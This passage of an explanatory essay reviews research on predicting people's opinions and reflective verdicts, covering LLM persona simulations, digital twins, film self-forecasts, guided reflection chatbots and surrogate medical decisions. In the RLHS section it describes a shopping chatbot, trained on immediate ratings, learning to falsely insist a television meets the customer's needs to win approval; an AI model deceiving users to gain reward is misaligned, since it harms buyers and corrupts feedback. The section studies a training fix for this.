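To simulate reflection, researchers can add text to the prompt, such as a briefing, arguments from other people, or an account of how a decision turned out. They can also let the model reason at length before it answers. The model then gives a number or picks an option. It would be better for a forecaster to ask for a probability for each option, because a single answer doesn't show how close the second choice was.

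Reproducing someone's present opinion is a different task from reproducing how it changes. Suppose Alice rates a policy 6 out of 10 now and would rate it 4 after a briefing. One simulation gives 6 both times, which matches her present opinion but misses the change. Another gives 3 before the briefing and 4 after it, which matches her final rating but has it rising instead of falling. A forecaster who added this second simulation's change to her real answer of 6 would predict 7, which is further from 4 than a prediction of no change.

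### Two hours of interview

The best-known test of persona simulation concerns present opinions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life and views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on topics such as politics, religion and family, twice, two weeks apart. A language model read each person's interview transcript and predicted that person's survey answers.

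The first version of the study became known for an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the simulations were 85% as accurate at predicting participants' answers as the participants were at repeating them two weeks later, not that the simulations matched 85% of the answers. The ratio was about 70% for simulations given only demographic facts.

Park and colleagues have since revised the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The last column of this table shows each accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency.

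| Basis for the prediction | Matches the person's answer | Relative to own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The relative figures look impressive partly because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%. A person's own consistency is also lower than the noise ceiling, which could be as high as 89% ($\sqrt{0.795} \approx 0.89$), because an error in either of the person's two answers makes them differ.

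Even so, knowing the person clearly helped. The combined simulation closed two thirds of the gap between always predicting the most common answer and matching people's own consistency, while demographics closed about a twentieth. The simulation's gain was much larger than what the personalized reward models achieved with real users.

Some of the accuracy comes from finding answers in the transcript. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview questions, but participants still stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions in their interviews and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. This works for opinions and circumstances that people already have, but no transcript contains the conclusion Alice would reach after five days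 of research she hasn't done.

Giving models more information about a person has improved accuracy more than using better models. Park and colleagues ran the interview simulation for 50 participants on a series of OpenAI models with the same prompt. Accuracy rose by 5 points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, which reached 70%, the same as Claude Opus 5.5 for those participants. Adding the interview and survey answers to a demographic description improved accuracy by 12 points.

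The simulations were worse at predicting people's actions. When participants played games in which they could share or keep real money, none of the prompted simulations predicted their choices better than guessing the average for each game. Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of their values may not show how they behave when money or reputation is at stake.

The study's closest test of change is a set of five experiments in which each participant read one of two versions of a scenario. The simulations exaggerated the difference in responses between the versions, by a median factor of 8.2 when based on demographics and 4.9 when based on interviews and surveys. No participant answered both versions, so this is evidence about groups only, but it suggests that models overestimate how much people react to what they read.

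(Three of the researchers have co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations. They collected the data before founding it.)

### New questions for digital twins

A digital twin is a simulation of a real person based on a large amount of data about them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods, and gave the twins the same questions.

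Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error, measured as a share of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. A model given only people's demographics scored 0.746, one given no information about them scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Using hundreds of answers per person therefore improved accuracy by 0.002 over using demographics alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

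The twins were somewhat better at ranking people. For each question, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers, and it averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone. Ranking can improve even when accuracy doesn't. For example, if two demographically similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4, demographics might predict 3 for both, while the twins predict 3 and 5. Every prediction would be off by one point, but only the twins' predictions would put the two people in the right order.

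Peng and colleagues note that Park's team reported much higher correlations, but calculated them across questions for each person. This is an easier test because a model can score well without distinguishing one person from another. If nearly everyone values family highly and stamp collecting very little, a model that gives those two answers for everyone will correlate well with each person.

The revised study by Park and colleagues addresses part of this criticism. Their demographic simulations agreed more often with a simulation of nobody in particular (75%) than with the actual person (61%), just as Peng and colleagues had found for their twins. Simulations based on interviews and survey answers agreed more often with the actual person (73%) than with the simulation of nobody in particular (64%). But the General Social Survey covers much of the same ground as the interviews, whereas Peng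 and colleagues deliberately used new topics. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which did no better than the older GPT-4.1. Their weaker result is probably the better guide to how well a model would predict someone's verdict on an unfamiliar question.

In other tests too, predictions can have low error while saying little about the particular person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) examined predictions of people's personality scores and found that many models' predictions were close to what one would guess about anybody. Such predictions have a low average error because most people are near the average.

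Peng and colleagues' twins also tended to answer questions with a correct answer perfectly, which the participants did not. This is a particular problem for simulating quick reactions. A model asked for Alice's answer after 20 seconds may have been trained on text about Romney's record, so its "quick" answer could already include what Alice would only learn from research. The simulated change would then be too small.

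Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed Americans pairs of invented life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another participant's choice did, even though the model had no information about the person.

Suppose 70% of people prefer the first life in a pair. A model that always picks the majority's choice is right 70% of the time, but two randomly chosen people agree only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference for about 86% to 92% of the pairs. They say their study cannot establish whether the model can reveal a specific individual's preferences.

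### Examples in the prompt

Past decisions seem to be the most direct evidence of how someone decides. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used data from 132 people who had each made 40 choices between two kidney patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The researchers put 20 of a person's choices in a language model's prompt and had it predict the other 20. For comparison, they fitted two small conventional models separately for each person, using the same 20 choices that were in the prompt.

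| Model | Without examples | With 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Decision tree fitted to the person | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network fitted to the person | – | 82.4% |

When given examples, the eight language models tested scored between 51% and 64%, and some scored lower than they had without examples. The examples did contain useful information, since the small network extracted it.

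Much of that information may be about people in general. In another test, the researchers trained models on everyone's choices together. A similar network scored 76.6%, and Qwen-3-14B, an open language model, improved from 58.0% to 76.7%. The two tests divided the data differently, so the difference between 77% and 82% only roughly indicates how much a person's own priorities add. Qwen's improvement suggests that language models can learn this task from training, even though examples in a prompt barely helped.

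A forecaster also couldn't get good probabilities by asking these models the same question many times, because their answers vary too little. For 14 pairs of patients, 17% of people's answers went against the majority. When the researchers gave each model the same pairs 60 times, only 0.2% to 6% of its answers differed from its usual choice.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are old models, and newer ones may use examples better. On the General Social Survey, Claude Opus 5.5, given interviews and survey answers, did about as well (72.8%) as a conventional model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions (72.6%). Dickerson and colleagues didn't test reflection, but anyone who uses a language model to predict what people would conclude after reflection can easily make the same comparison by fitting a small model to the same data.

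### Personas read a briefing

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested whether models reproduce people's changes of opinion. For each of 526 participants in the 2019 America in One Room poll, they wrote a persona from 13 attributes: party, gender, age, race, education, income, state, region, type of area, housing, marital status, employment and LGBT identification. They kept 72 of the poll's questions, 47 of them about policy.

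A model first received a persona and a question, and had to reply with a number from 0 to 10. A separate prompt added the poll's briefing to the same persona and question. The simulated change is the second number minus the first. The second prompt didn't include the model's first answer, because participants hadn't seen theirs when they filled in the second survey.

Wali and Tayyab focused on five statements about "those people", meaning supporters of the opposing party. One statement was that these supporters "just don't know enough". A negative number in the table means less hostility after the briefing.

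| | Average change | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 526 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 526 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 100 |

People became slightly less hostile, while GPT-5.1's Democratic, Republican and independent personas all became more hostile. The Gemini, Claude and Llama personas became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as people did. DeepSeek's personas hardly changed.

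Gemini's overshoot is exaggerated because the average scores one of the five statements backwards. That statement is friendly, since it grants that the other side has good reasons. Participants' agreement with it rose by 1.01 points, but the average of −0.21 counts this as a rise in hostility. If we reverse that statement's scale, participants' hostility fell by 0.62 points and Gemini's by 1.31, so Gemini overshot by a factor of about two instead of six and a half. The factors for Claude and Llama would probably shrink as well. GPT-5.1 still moved in the wrong direction, by 0.53 points.

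### The pasta control

To check whether the content of the briefing mattered, Wali and Tayyab replaced it with Wikipedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility then fell by 0.75 points for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Since GPT-5.1 can produce a fall in hostility after non-political reading, Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers the difference between the two models.

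In the control condition, reading about pasta reduced the personas' hostility more than three times as much as deliberation reduced real people's, averaged in the same way. So part of the simulated change of mind comes from having any long text in the prompt. If the effect of having a long text and the effect of its content add up, the political briefing's content changed GPT-5.1's answers by +1.25 and Gemini's by −0.61. Any simulation of reflection needs a control like this, for the same reason that Hewitt and colleagues had some participants talk to a chatbot about travel.

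### Stereotypes and missing people

Wali and Tayyab attribute this to the models answering from a stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing. They call this self-sycophancy, meaning that the model conforms to its own picture of, say, a Republican, instead of telling users what they want to hear, as in ordinary sycophancy.

Wali and Tayyab's main evidence comes from replacing "those people" with the name of a party. After the briefing, GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile to the other party (+0.24) and much less critical of their own (−1.09), which fits the stereotype of an angry partisan. Gemini's personas became less hostile to the other party (−0.34) and scored higher on the statements about their own (+0.42). Wali and Tayyab call this favouritism towards one's own party, but that is hard to reconcile with the scores because four of the five statements are criticisms.

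Naming the party also brought Gemini's change towards the other party much closer to that of real people. Some of the original overshoot may therefore have come from the vague words "those people", which the poll's participants could understand from context. Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that they can't tell from the models' answers alone whether stored stereotypes or some other learned association produced them.

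For predicting individuals, the average change matters less than which way each person moved. Participants' answers to the five statements moved by an average of 2.09 points in either direction, though some of that movement is noise. The net change was only 0.21 points. Wali and Tayyab compared each participant with the matching GPT-5.1 persona on questions where both had moved. Averaged across personas, the two moved in opposite directions 52.6% of the time, so a coin flip would have predicted the direction about as well.

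The personas' thirteen attributes leave out most of what could help predict a person's change of mind. As with informed-opinion imputation, two people who share all thirteen get the same prediction. The personas also didn't include participants' own first answers, and the models guessed some of those badly. On the statement that the other side believes untrue things, participants averaged 7.67 before the briefing, while GPT-5.1's personas averaged 4.47. A persona that starts near the middle of the scale has more room to become hostile than a person who starts near the top. Wali and Tayyab agree that the attributes limit how far we can trust the size of the simulated changes, though they think this limitation doesn't as easily explain why the changes went in the wrong direction. A forecaster who has Alice's quick reaction should include it in the prompt, though this study didn't test that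 approach.

The models also followed a different protocol from the real participants, who talked in small groups and heard competing experts answer questions. The models only read a briefing. They had to reply with just a number, and GPT-5.1 and Claude ran with extended reasoning switched off, so in effect the models gave quick reactions to what they had read.

Wali and Tayyab modified the procedure in several ways, but none of them corrected both the direction and the size of the simulated change. When Gemini reasoned step by step, its change was still 5.7 times the human change by their original measure. Adding comments from simulated participants reduced GPT-5.1's rise in hostility from 0.50 to 0.17, but increased Gemini's change from 6.5 to 18 times the human change.

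The tests took place in December 2025 and January 2026, and much stronger models have come out since. Park and colleagues' results show that newer models reproduce present opinions somewhat better, but a model can do that and still mispredict how opinions change. Wali and Tayyab recommend first polling a small number of real people on the topic, then discarding a model if its simulated opinions shift in the wrong direction and scaling down the shifts if they are too large. Scaling can correct the average change, but it doesn't identify which people will change their minds.

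### Feedback after an imagined outcome

Reflection can also mean finding out how a decision turned out. Liang and colleagues simulate this step in the training method behind the shopping chatbot that left fewer buyers with regrets. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. It works as follows:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy something.
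2. A language model acting as a "world model" simulates the outcome, for example that the television arrives and turns out not to have 8K resolution.
3. The simulated customer compares two such episodes, knowing how both ended, and picks the better service.
4. The developers train the chatbot to produce more conversations like the preferred ones.

Ordinary feedback skips the second step, so the customer has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Let $U(s)$ be how good outcome $s$ is for the customer. Immediate approval and approval in hindsight are then roughly

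$$V_{\text{now}} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s) \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s w(s)\,U(s)$$

where $b(s)$ is how likely the customer thinks the outcome is after talking to the chatbot, and $w(s)$ is how likely the world model makes it.

Suppose a suitable television is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0, and the television has a 30% chance of being suitable. An honest chatbot tells the customer this. Buying would be worth $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ on average, so the customer doesn't buy and the value is 0. A chatbot that insists the television is suitable might convince the customer that the chance is 90%. The customer then expects a value of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, buys the television and gives a good rating, so immediate feedback rewards the false claim. In the world model the chance is still 30%, so hindsight feedback scores the purchase at −0.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 for the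 honest answer.

The world model doesn't have to be perfect. If it wrongly put the chance at 50%, the false claim would earn a reward of 0, no more than honesty. At 60%, the purchase would earn a positive reward, so a bad enough world model can still train the chatbot to make the false claim. But the chatbot can't raise the world model's estimate by exaggerating to the customer.

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models with about 10,000 comparisons for each task, and used a larger Llama model to simulate both the customer and the world. Training on immediate feedback raised the customers' ratings but lowered the actual value of their purchases. Training on hindsight feedback raised both. The pattern was similar for simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice.

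In the study with 200 real people, the researchers also scored each decision. Buying something that failed the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1. People who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback averaged −0.16, and those who used the hindsight-trained one averaged 0.43. Immediate ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot correlated with the value of people's decisions, while ratings of the other chatbot did not correlate significantly.

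RLHS improves a chatbot for customers in general and doesn't make predictions about a named person. Someone could adapt it by simulating the outcome of Nadia's job offer and then her reaction. A program can check a product list to see whether a television has 8K resolution, but it can't look up whether Nadia would make friends in the new city or how much she would come to mind living apart from her partner. Those things depend on Nadia, so the world model would have to predict much of her verdict before it could show her the outcome.

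## Asking the person: self-forecasts and guided reflection

Nadia may know better than any program how she would like living in the new city. She remembers her last move, and she knows how she feels on the second evening of a work trip. A forecaster could ask her for a self-forecast, a person's own prediction of their reflective verdict. This can differ from her quick reaction. For example, she may want to stay where she is but expect a weekend in the new city to change her mind. A forecaster could also help her think through a few cases, then use what she says to predict her verdict on other cases.

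### 551 guesses about films

In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared self-forecasts with a recommender system. Between March 2023 and May 2024, a box on the MovieLens homepage showed members a film title and asked whether they had seen the film. Members who said no then guessed how they would rate it, from half a star to five stars, and said how sure they were. Out of 26,020 guesses, members followed up 551 with a rating at least a day later. These came from 277 members, and the median wait was 58 days. (The researchers left out ratings from the first day. Most of those came within half an hour, too soon for anyone to have watched the film, so the members were probably correcting a mistake.)

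The researchers compared each guess with MovieLens's own prediction and with predictions from three models they trained. The first was a latent-factor model. The second, the neighbourhood model, used the member's ratings of the 20 most similar films. The third, a combined model, used all the other forecasts plus facts about the film and the member, with weights learned from other members' results.

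| Forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| MovieLens prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
| Latent-factor model | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| Neighbourhood model | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |

Adding the member's guess to the combined model cut its average squared error by 26%, from 0.921 to 0.685. Adding the models' information to the guess helped much less, and that small gain could be due to chance.

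MovieLens scored low partly because most of the 551 films came from the hundred it ranked highest for the member making the guess, so its predictions for them were all much alike. But the trained models had up to 33 million ratings to learn from, including everything the member had rated before making the guess. Without the member's latest ratings, the latent-factor model's correlation would have been only 0.42, which would have made the members' guesses look better than they were.

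Chen, Zheng and Zhu explain the result by splitting a rating into four parts:

$$\text{rating} = \text{film's general appeal} + \text{member's generosity} + \text{personal match} + \text{noise}$$

Suppose a film's appeal is 3.5 stars and Alice tends to rate 0.3 above average, but this film suits her badly (−1.0) and she watches it on a good evening (+0.2). She gives it 3 stars. A recommender can estimate the first two parts well, and it can estimate some of the match from her past ratings, but it can't detect that she disliked the trailer. In the data, members' guesses correlated 0.63 with the part of the rating that the film's and the member's averages didn't explain, compared with at most 0.47 for the models' predictions.

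### Where the models drew level

The last column of the table uses pairs of films that the same member later rated differently. Only 77 members had such a pair, so the members' lead of 5 to 8 points over the trained models could easily be chance. When at least 90 days passed between guess and rating, the neighbourhood model ordered 73% of pairs correctly and the members only 56%, though this comparison included just 27 members. The members' guesses still had the higher correlation.

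The models also did as well as the members, or slightly better, on old films with many ratings. In 238 cases, members said they hadn't seen a film that they had rated, typically about four years earlier. Their guesses correlated 0.67 with the forgotten rating, compared with 0.70 and 0.73 for the trained latent-factor and neighbourhood models. The models had a lot of data for these predictions, since the films had a median of nearly 19,000 ratings and the members had rated nearly 2,000 films each.

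Those cases also help with another worry, that people might rate a film to match what they had predicted. A guess can't influence a rating that already exists. (A half-remembered viewing could have influenced the guess, however.)

### Most people don't answer

Members ignored 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts. MovieLens showed about 5,450 prompts for every guess that the researchers could check.

The guesses they could check were also unrepresentative, because people watch films they expect to like. Members later rated 10.2% of the films they had guessed at five stars, but 0.6% of those they had guessed at one. The researchers tried to correct for this by giving more weight to guesses that were less likely to be followed by a rating, so that a guess with a 1% chance would count ten times as much as one with a 10% chance. For films with at least 195 earlier ratings, the members' correlation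 then rose to 0.75, compared with 0.53 for the latent-factor model.

The correction works only if, given everything the researchers measured, the chance that a member rates a film doesn't depend on what the rating would be. It would fail if many members started a film they expected to love, switched it off after half an hour and never rated it. It also doesn't cover members who ignored the prompt. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest a cleaner test, in which people make forecasts and then watch films the researchers assign.

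### From films to moral and political verdicts

One lesson that probably carries over is to ask about the particular question. Summaries of members' earlier guesses, even when weighted towards similar films, added no detectable value to the models, while the member's guess about the current film still cut the error substantially. So a site that has learned that Alice expects to enjoy action films more than a model predicts should still ask her about each new one. Likewise, a forecaster who knows how Alice usually changes her mind should still ask her about the claim at hand, because something specific to that claim, such as a cousin on the Massachusetts payroll, may affect her answer.

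Film lovers have practice that Alice lacks. They have guessed how much they would like hundreds of films, then watched them and found out. Few people have spent five days researching a political claim, let alone done it often enough to learn how their opinions respond. Film ratings are also more stable. When members rated the same film twice, about three years apart, the ratings correlated 0.86, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a correlation of 0.66 for moral dilemmas after a week. The samples and scales differ, but moral verdicts seem to be less predictable, whoever makes the forecast.

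Self-forecasts about factual claims also have a logical problem. If Alice says 50% now but expects research to bring her down to 20%, she already has a reason to say 20%. A perfectly consistent person's average forecast of their later probability equals their present probability, so the forecast can't improve on the quick-answer baseline. Real people are less consistent, and Alice may know that her 20-second answer was lazy, so her forecast could help. It would still be more useful to ask how likely she is to end up below 10% or above 90%, since two people who both say 50% can differ a lot in how settled they are.

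Preferences don't have this problem. Nadia can dislike the idea of moving and sensibly predict that she would be glad of it in a year. Moral questions fall in between. Someone who expects an argument to persuade them has usually half accepted it already, but they may have no idea how they will judge one they haven't heard.

A public forecast might also commit a person to their prediction. Someone who has told a discussion group that they won't change their mind may be reluctant to do so in front of the group, whereas a private star rating creates little such pressure.

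### A stranger's date

Research on affective forecasting (predicting one's own future feelings) seems to show that we shouldn't trust self-forecasts at all. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) had 25 women predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's profile and photograph, and others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Knowing the other woman's reaction halved the error, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*.

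In the second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel if a peer assigned them an unflattering personality type. Those who knew how another student had felt made errors 63% smaller than those who had read descriptions of the types. Most people expected the opposite. When asked about a future date, 84% of the women thought the profile and photograph would help them predict their feelings more accurately.

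Participants in these experiments all forecast their own feelings and differed only in what they knew, so the results don't show that an algorithm beats the person. The film study doesn't contradict these results, since MovieLens members could have read reviews or talked to friends before guessing. A forecaster could combine the two approaches by recording Alice's quick answer, telling her where other people ended up after the same research, and then asking where she expects to end up.

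Other people's reactions are more useful for predicting a person's own when people are alike. In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), Gilbert said that two random people would rank all human experiences with 99 percent overlap, but the article notes that his method works poorly where responses vary widely. *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste*, which tested the idea with music and short films, found that the gain depends on how diverse the crowd is and how similar its tastes are to the person's own. Other people's reactions are therefore a better guide to how someone would feel about an insult, which nearly everyone dislikes, than to what they would conclude about abortion, on which people disagree even after thinking hard.

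Later work has also been more favorable to self-forecasts. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 people each evening for a week how they would feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100. On average, people overestimated their positive feelings by 2 to 3 points. Their accuracy about negative feelings depended on when the researchers measured the outcome. People overestimated these feelings by nearly 6 points compared with ratings made during the day, but not at all compared with a rating made that evening.

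Individual forecasts were less accurate than these averages. When someone predicted a day 10 points more positive than usual, their ratings that day were only about 2.6 points higher. Such predictions are still useful to a forecaster if they tend to point in the right direction, because a regression can estimate how much to shrink them.

### Reflecting on a few cases

People often can't state a general rule for what they want, but they can criticize examples. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law turned such criticism into a reward model for each person. They asked 21 participants what counts as respectful behaviour in a simple game, in which four characters each own a quarter of a small orchard. One of them, in blue, earns points by picking apples and might wander onto its neighbours' land. The procedure had four steps:

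1. A program sorted recordings of the blue character's behaviour into groups and showed the participant a typical one from each. The participant said whether it was respectful, and why.
2. A language model, GPT-3.5, guessed which features the participant was relying on and suggested others to consider. The participant explained why each did or didn't matter. Anyone whose definition changed could go back over the examples once.
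3. The program chose a further example that the model was unsure about, and the participant judged that too. Uncertainty was 1 minus the gap between the probabilities of "respectful" and "disrespectful", so 55% against 45% scored 0.9, and 90% against 10% scored 0.2.
4. The language model read the whole conversation and judged new recordings as that participant would.

Participants then labelled 50 recordings themselves. The researchers compared the method with the same language model given examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue. They also compared it with small neural networks trained on up to 30 of each person's labels. In a second study, nine people considered dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should endanger.

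| Method | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on the person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

(The first column gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on respectful and on disrespectful cases, so guessing scores 50%.)

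The dialogue helped in both studies, though the second was very small. But participants gave their labels after the dialogue, and several said in interviews that the model's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. The model with the full transcript may therefore have done better partly because it had read a conversation that influenced some of the answers it had to predict. Labels from before and after the dialogue would have shown how much people's views changed.

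The method also takes more time than its few examples suggest. It needed only about four to six, but the first study's conversations took 16 minutes on average. At the speed participants worked, 30 labels would have taken about eight minutes. For the car dilemmas, labelling was faster and more accurate. The program could describe each dilemma with 26 numbers, which suits a small network. Respect was harder to capture, and participants used 12 different features to judge it. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current one would probably extract more from the same conversation.

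### The interviewer leaves a mark

*Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) studied how a chatbot's way of asking changes what people say. The study recruited 128 people facing a big decision, such as whether to change jobs, have a child or move to another city. Each person first wrote down their thoughts alone, then talked with one of two chatbots for at least ten turns. Both chatbots used the same language model and avoided giving advice. The ordinary one had instructions to help people think more broadly and deeply, using head, heart and gut.

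The adaptive chatbot also sorted each thought as internal (feelings and values), external (facts and constraints) or experiential (past events), and scored each category by adding up the thoughts and their supporting details. Suppose Nadia has written three thoughts about money with four supporting details, and one thought about missing her partner with no details. Her external score is 7, her internal score is 1 and her experiential score is 0. The chatbot would then either ask about a past experience, perhaps her last move, or follow up on a thought she had barely developed.

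The researchers counted words associated with reasoning, emotion and intuition. People who talked to the ordinary chatbot used mostly reasoning words, even though its instructions mentioned all three. People who talked to the adaptive chatbot used fewer reasoning words (by 0.51 standard deviations) and more emotional and intuitive words (by 0.35 and 0.24). Of those who used the adaptive chatbot, 72% agreed that its questions had helped them integrate head, heart and gut, compared with 44% for the ordinary chatbot.

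Tarvirdians and colleagues' conclusion that the adaptive chatbot preserved people's own styles of thinking is doubtful. Among people who started with especially emotional or intuitive language, that language fell about as much with the adaptive chatbot as with the other one. Some of the fall was likely anyway, because the researchers had grouped people by how extreme their first text was. The adaptive chatbot's scripted questions also asked directly about emotions and past experiences. The word count treated past-tense verbs as a sign of intuition, so someone answering a question about their last move would score as more intuitive just for using the past tense.

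This matters for forecasting because a model that predicts Nadia's verdict from a transcript full of reasons may treat salary and rent as her main concerns only because the interviewer asked about little else. Participants in the study didn't have to make a decision, so we don't know whether the choice of chatbot would have changed a verdict. The worry is reasonable, though, because Rahman and colleagues found that a conversation can temporarily change how people rank their values.

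An interview can also change *when* people revise their opinions. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their view, what they actually knew and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video. Opinions changed after the private reflection in the chatbot condition, and after the group discussion in the other two. A "quick reaction" recorded after a seven-minute interview may therefore already include some of the change the researcher wants to predict.

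### When to ask and when to infer

Asking is worthwhile when the better prediction is worth more than the person's time:

$$s\,(E_{\text{without}} - E_{\text{with}}) > c$$

Here $E_{\text{without}}$ and $E_{\text{with}}$ are the expected errors without and with the person's answer, $s$ is how much each unit of error matters, and $c$ is the burden of asking. In the film study, the difference in squared error averaged 0.236. It was very hard to predict which films would benefit most. Chen, Zheng and Zhu trained a model to pick them, and the quarter it ranked highest accounted for 36% of the total gain, compared with 25% for a random quarter. A forecaster therefore has to rely on rougher signs.

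The best of these is how much people still disagree after reflecting. As with the kidney patients, knowing the person helps most on questions that divide people. The orchard and car studies fit this pattern. In the orchard study, participants disagreed more about respect, and the network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing. Participants agreed more about the car, and training on pooled labels worked nearly as well as training on the person's own.

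Other people's data therefore suffice when considered verdicts mostly agree, or when a model has many of them for this question and many from this person. They are also the better source for what the person can't know yet, such as what the research tends to turn up. On a new or divisive question, or one that turns on private circumstances, the forecaster should ask:

- First, what the person thinks now, before any briefing or conversation.
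- Then, how likely they think each possible verdict is after the specified reflection, and what would change their mind.
- If the cases are easy to describe and quick to judge, their verdicts on a few dozen of them. A guided dialogue makes more sense when the person is still working out what the question means, and the forecaster should then treat it as part of the reflection protocol.

Language models tend to ask too few questions by default. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) let 21 models ask simulated users up to five questions before answering them, and the models asked 1.42 on average. In 29% of cases, the answer a model tried to personalize suited the user worse than a generic one would have. Newer models may ask more, but a forecaster can also require a model to ask questions.

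In Nadia's case, we can use other people's data to find rents and how often people who moved for a job came to regret it, but we need to ask her how she expects to feel after three months of seeing her partner only at weekends.

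## Predicting the choices of patients who cannot decide

A patient in a coma can't say whether she wants doctors to restart her heart if it stops, so someone else has to decide. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, at least 70% of deaths in American intensive care units follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves.

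If the patient has written an advance directive, a document stating which treatments they would want, it takes priority. Otherwise a surrogate, usually a close relative, decides. In many Western countries the surrogate should decide as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgment. Surrogates who know too little about the patient's wishes to do this go by the patient's best interests instead. The rules differ between countries. Medicine is unusual in making it a duty to predict one person's choice.

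*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) divides substituted judgment into a question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would choose in the present circumstances if they had the capacity to decide. The moral claim is that doctors should then follow that choice. If the surrogate answers the question incorrectly, the patient receives a treatment they would not have chosen.

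### How well relatives predict

Researchers usually test surrogates with patients who can still answer for themselves. They describe a situation, ask the patient what they would want, and separately ask the surrogate to guess the patient's answer. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks recovery is unlikely. Researchers then ask whether doctors should try to revive the patient if their heart stops.

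*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) combines the results of 16 studies in which surrogates predicted patients' treatment choices, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than relatives assigned by law, and several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

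Talking about the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy in those studies either. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. Agreement in the review ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

Some of this variation comes from the questions. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatments for a stroke. Surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would choose a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so always predicting the drug would have been slightly more accurate.

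In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) found the same thing in Switzerland when they compared what 667 people believed their partner wanted with what the partner had said. The table compares surrogates in both studies with a rule that always predicts the patients' most common answer.

| Decision | Rule | Surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or nothing | 97.5% | 96% |
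| Clot-removal procedure or the drug | 90.5% | 87% |
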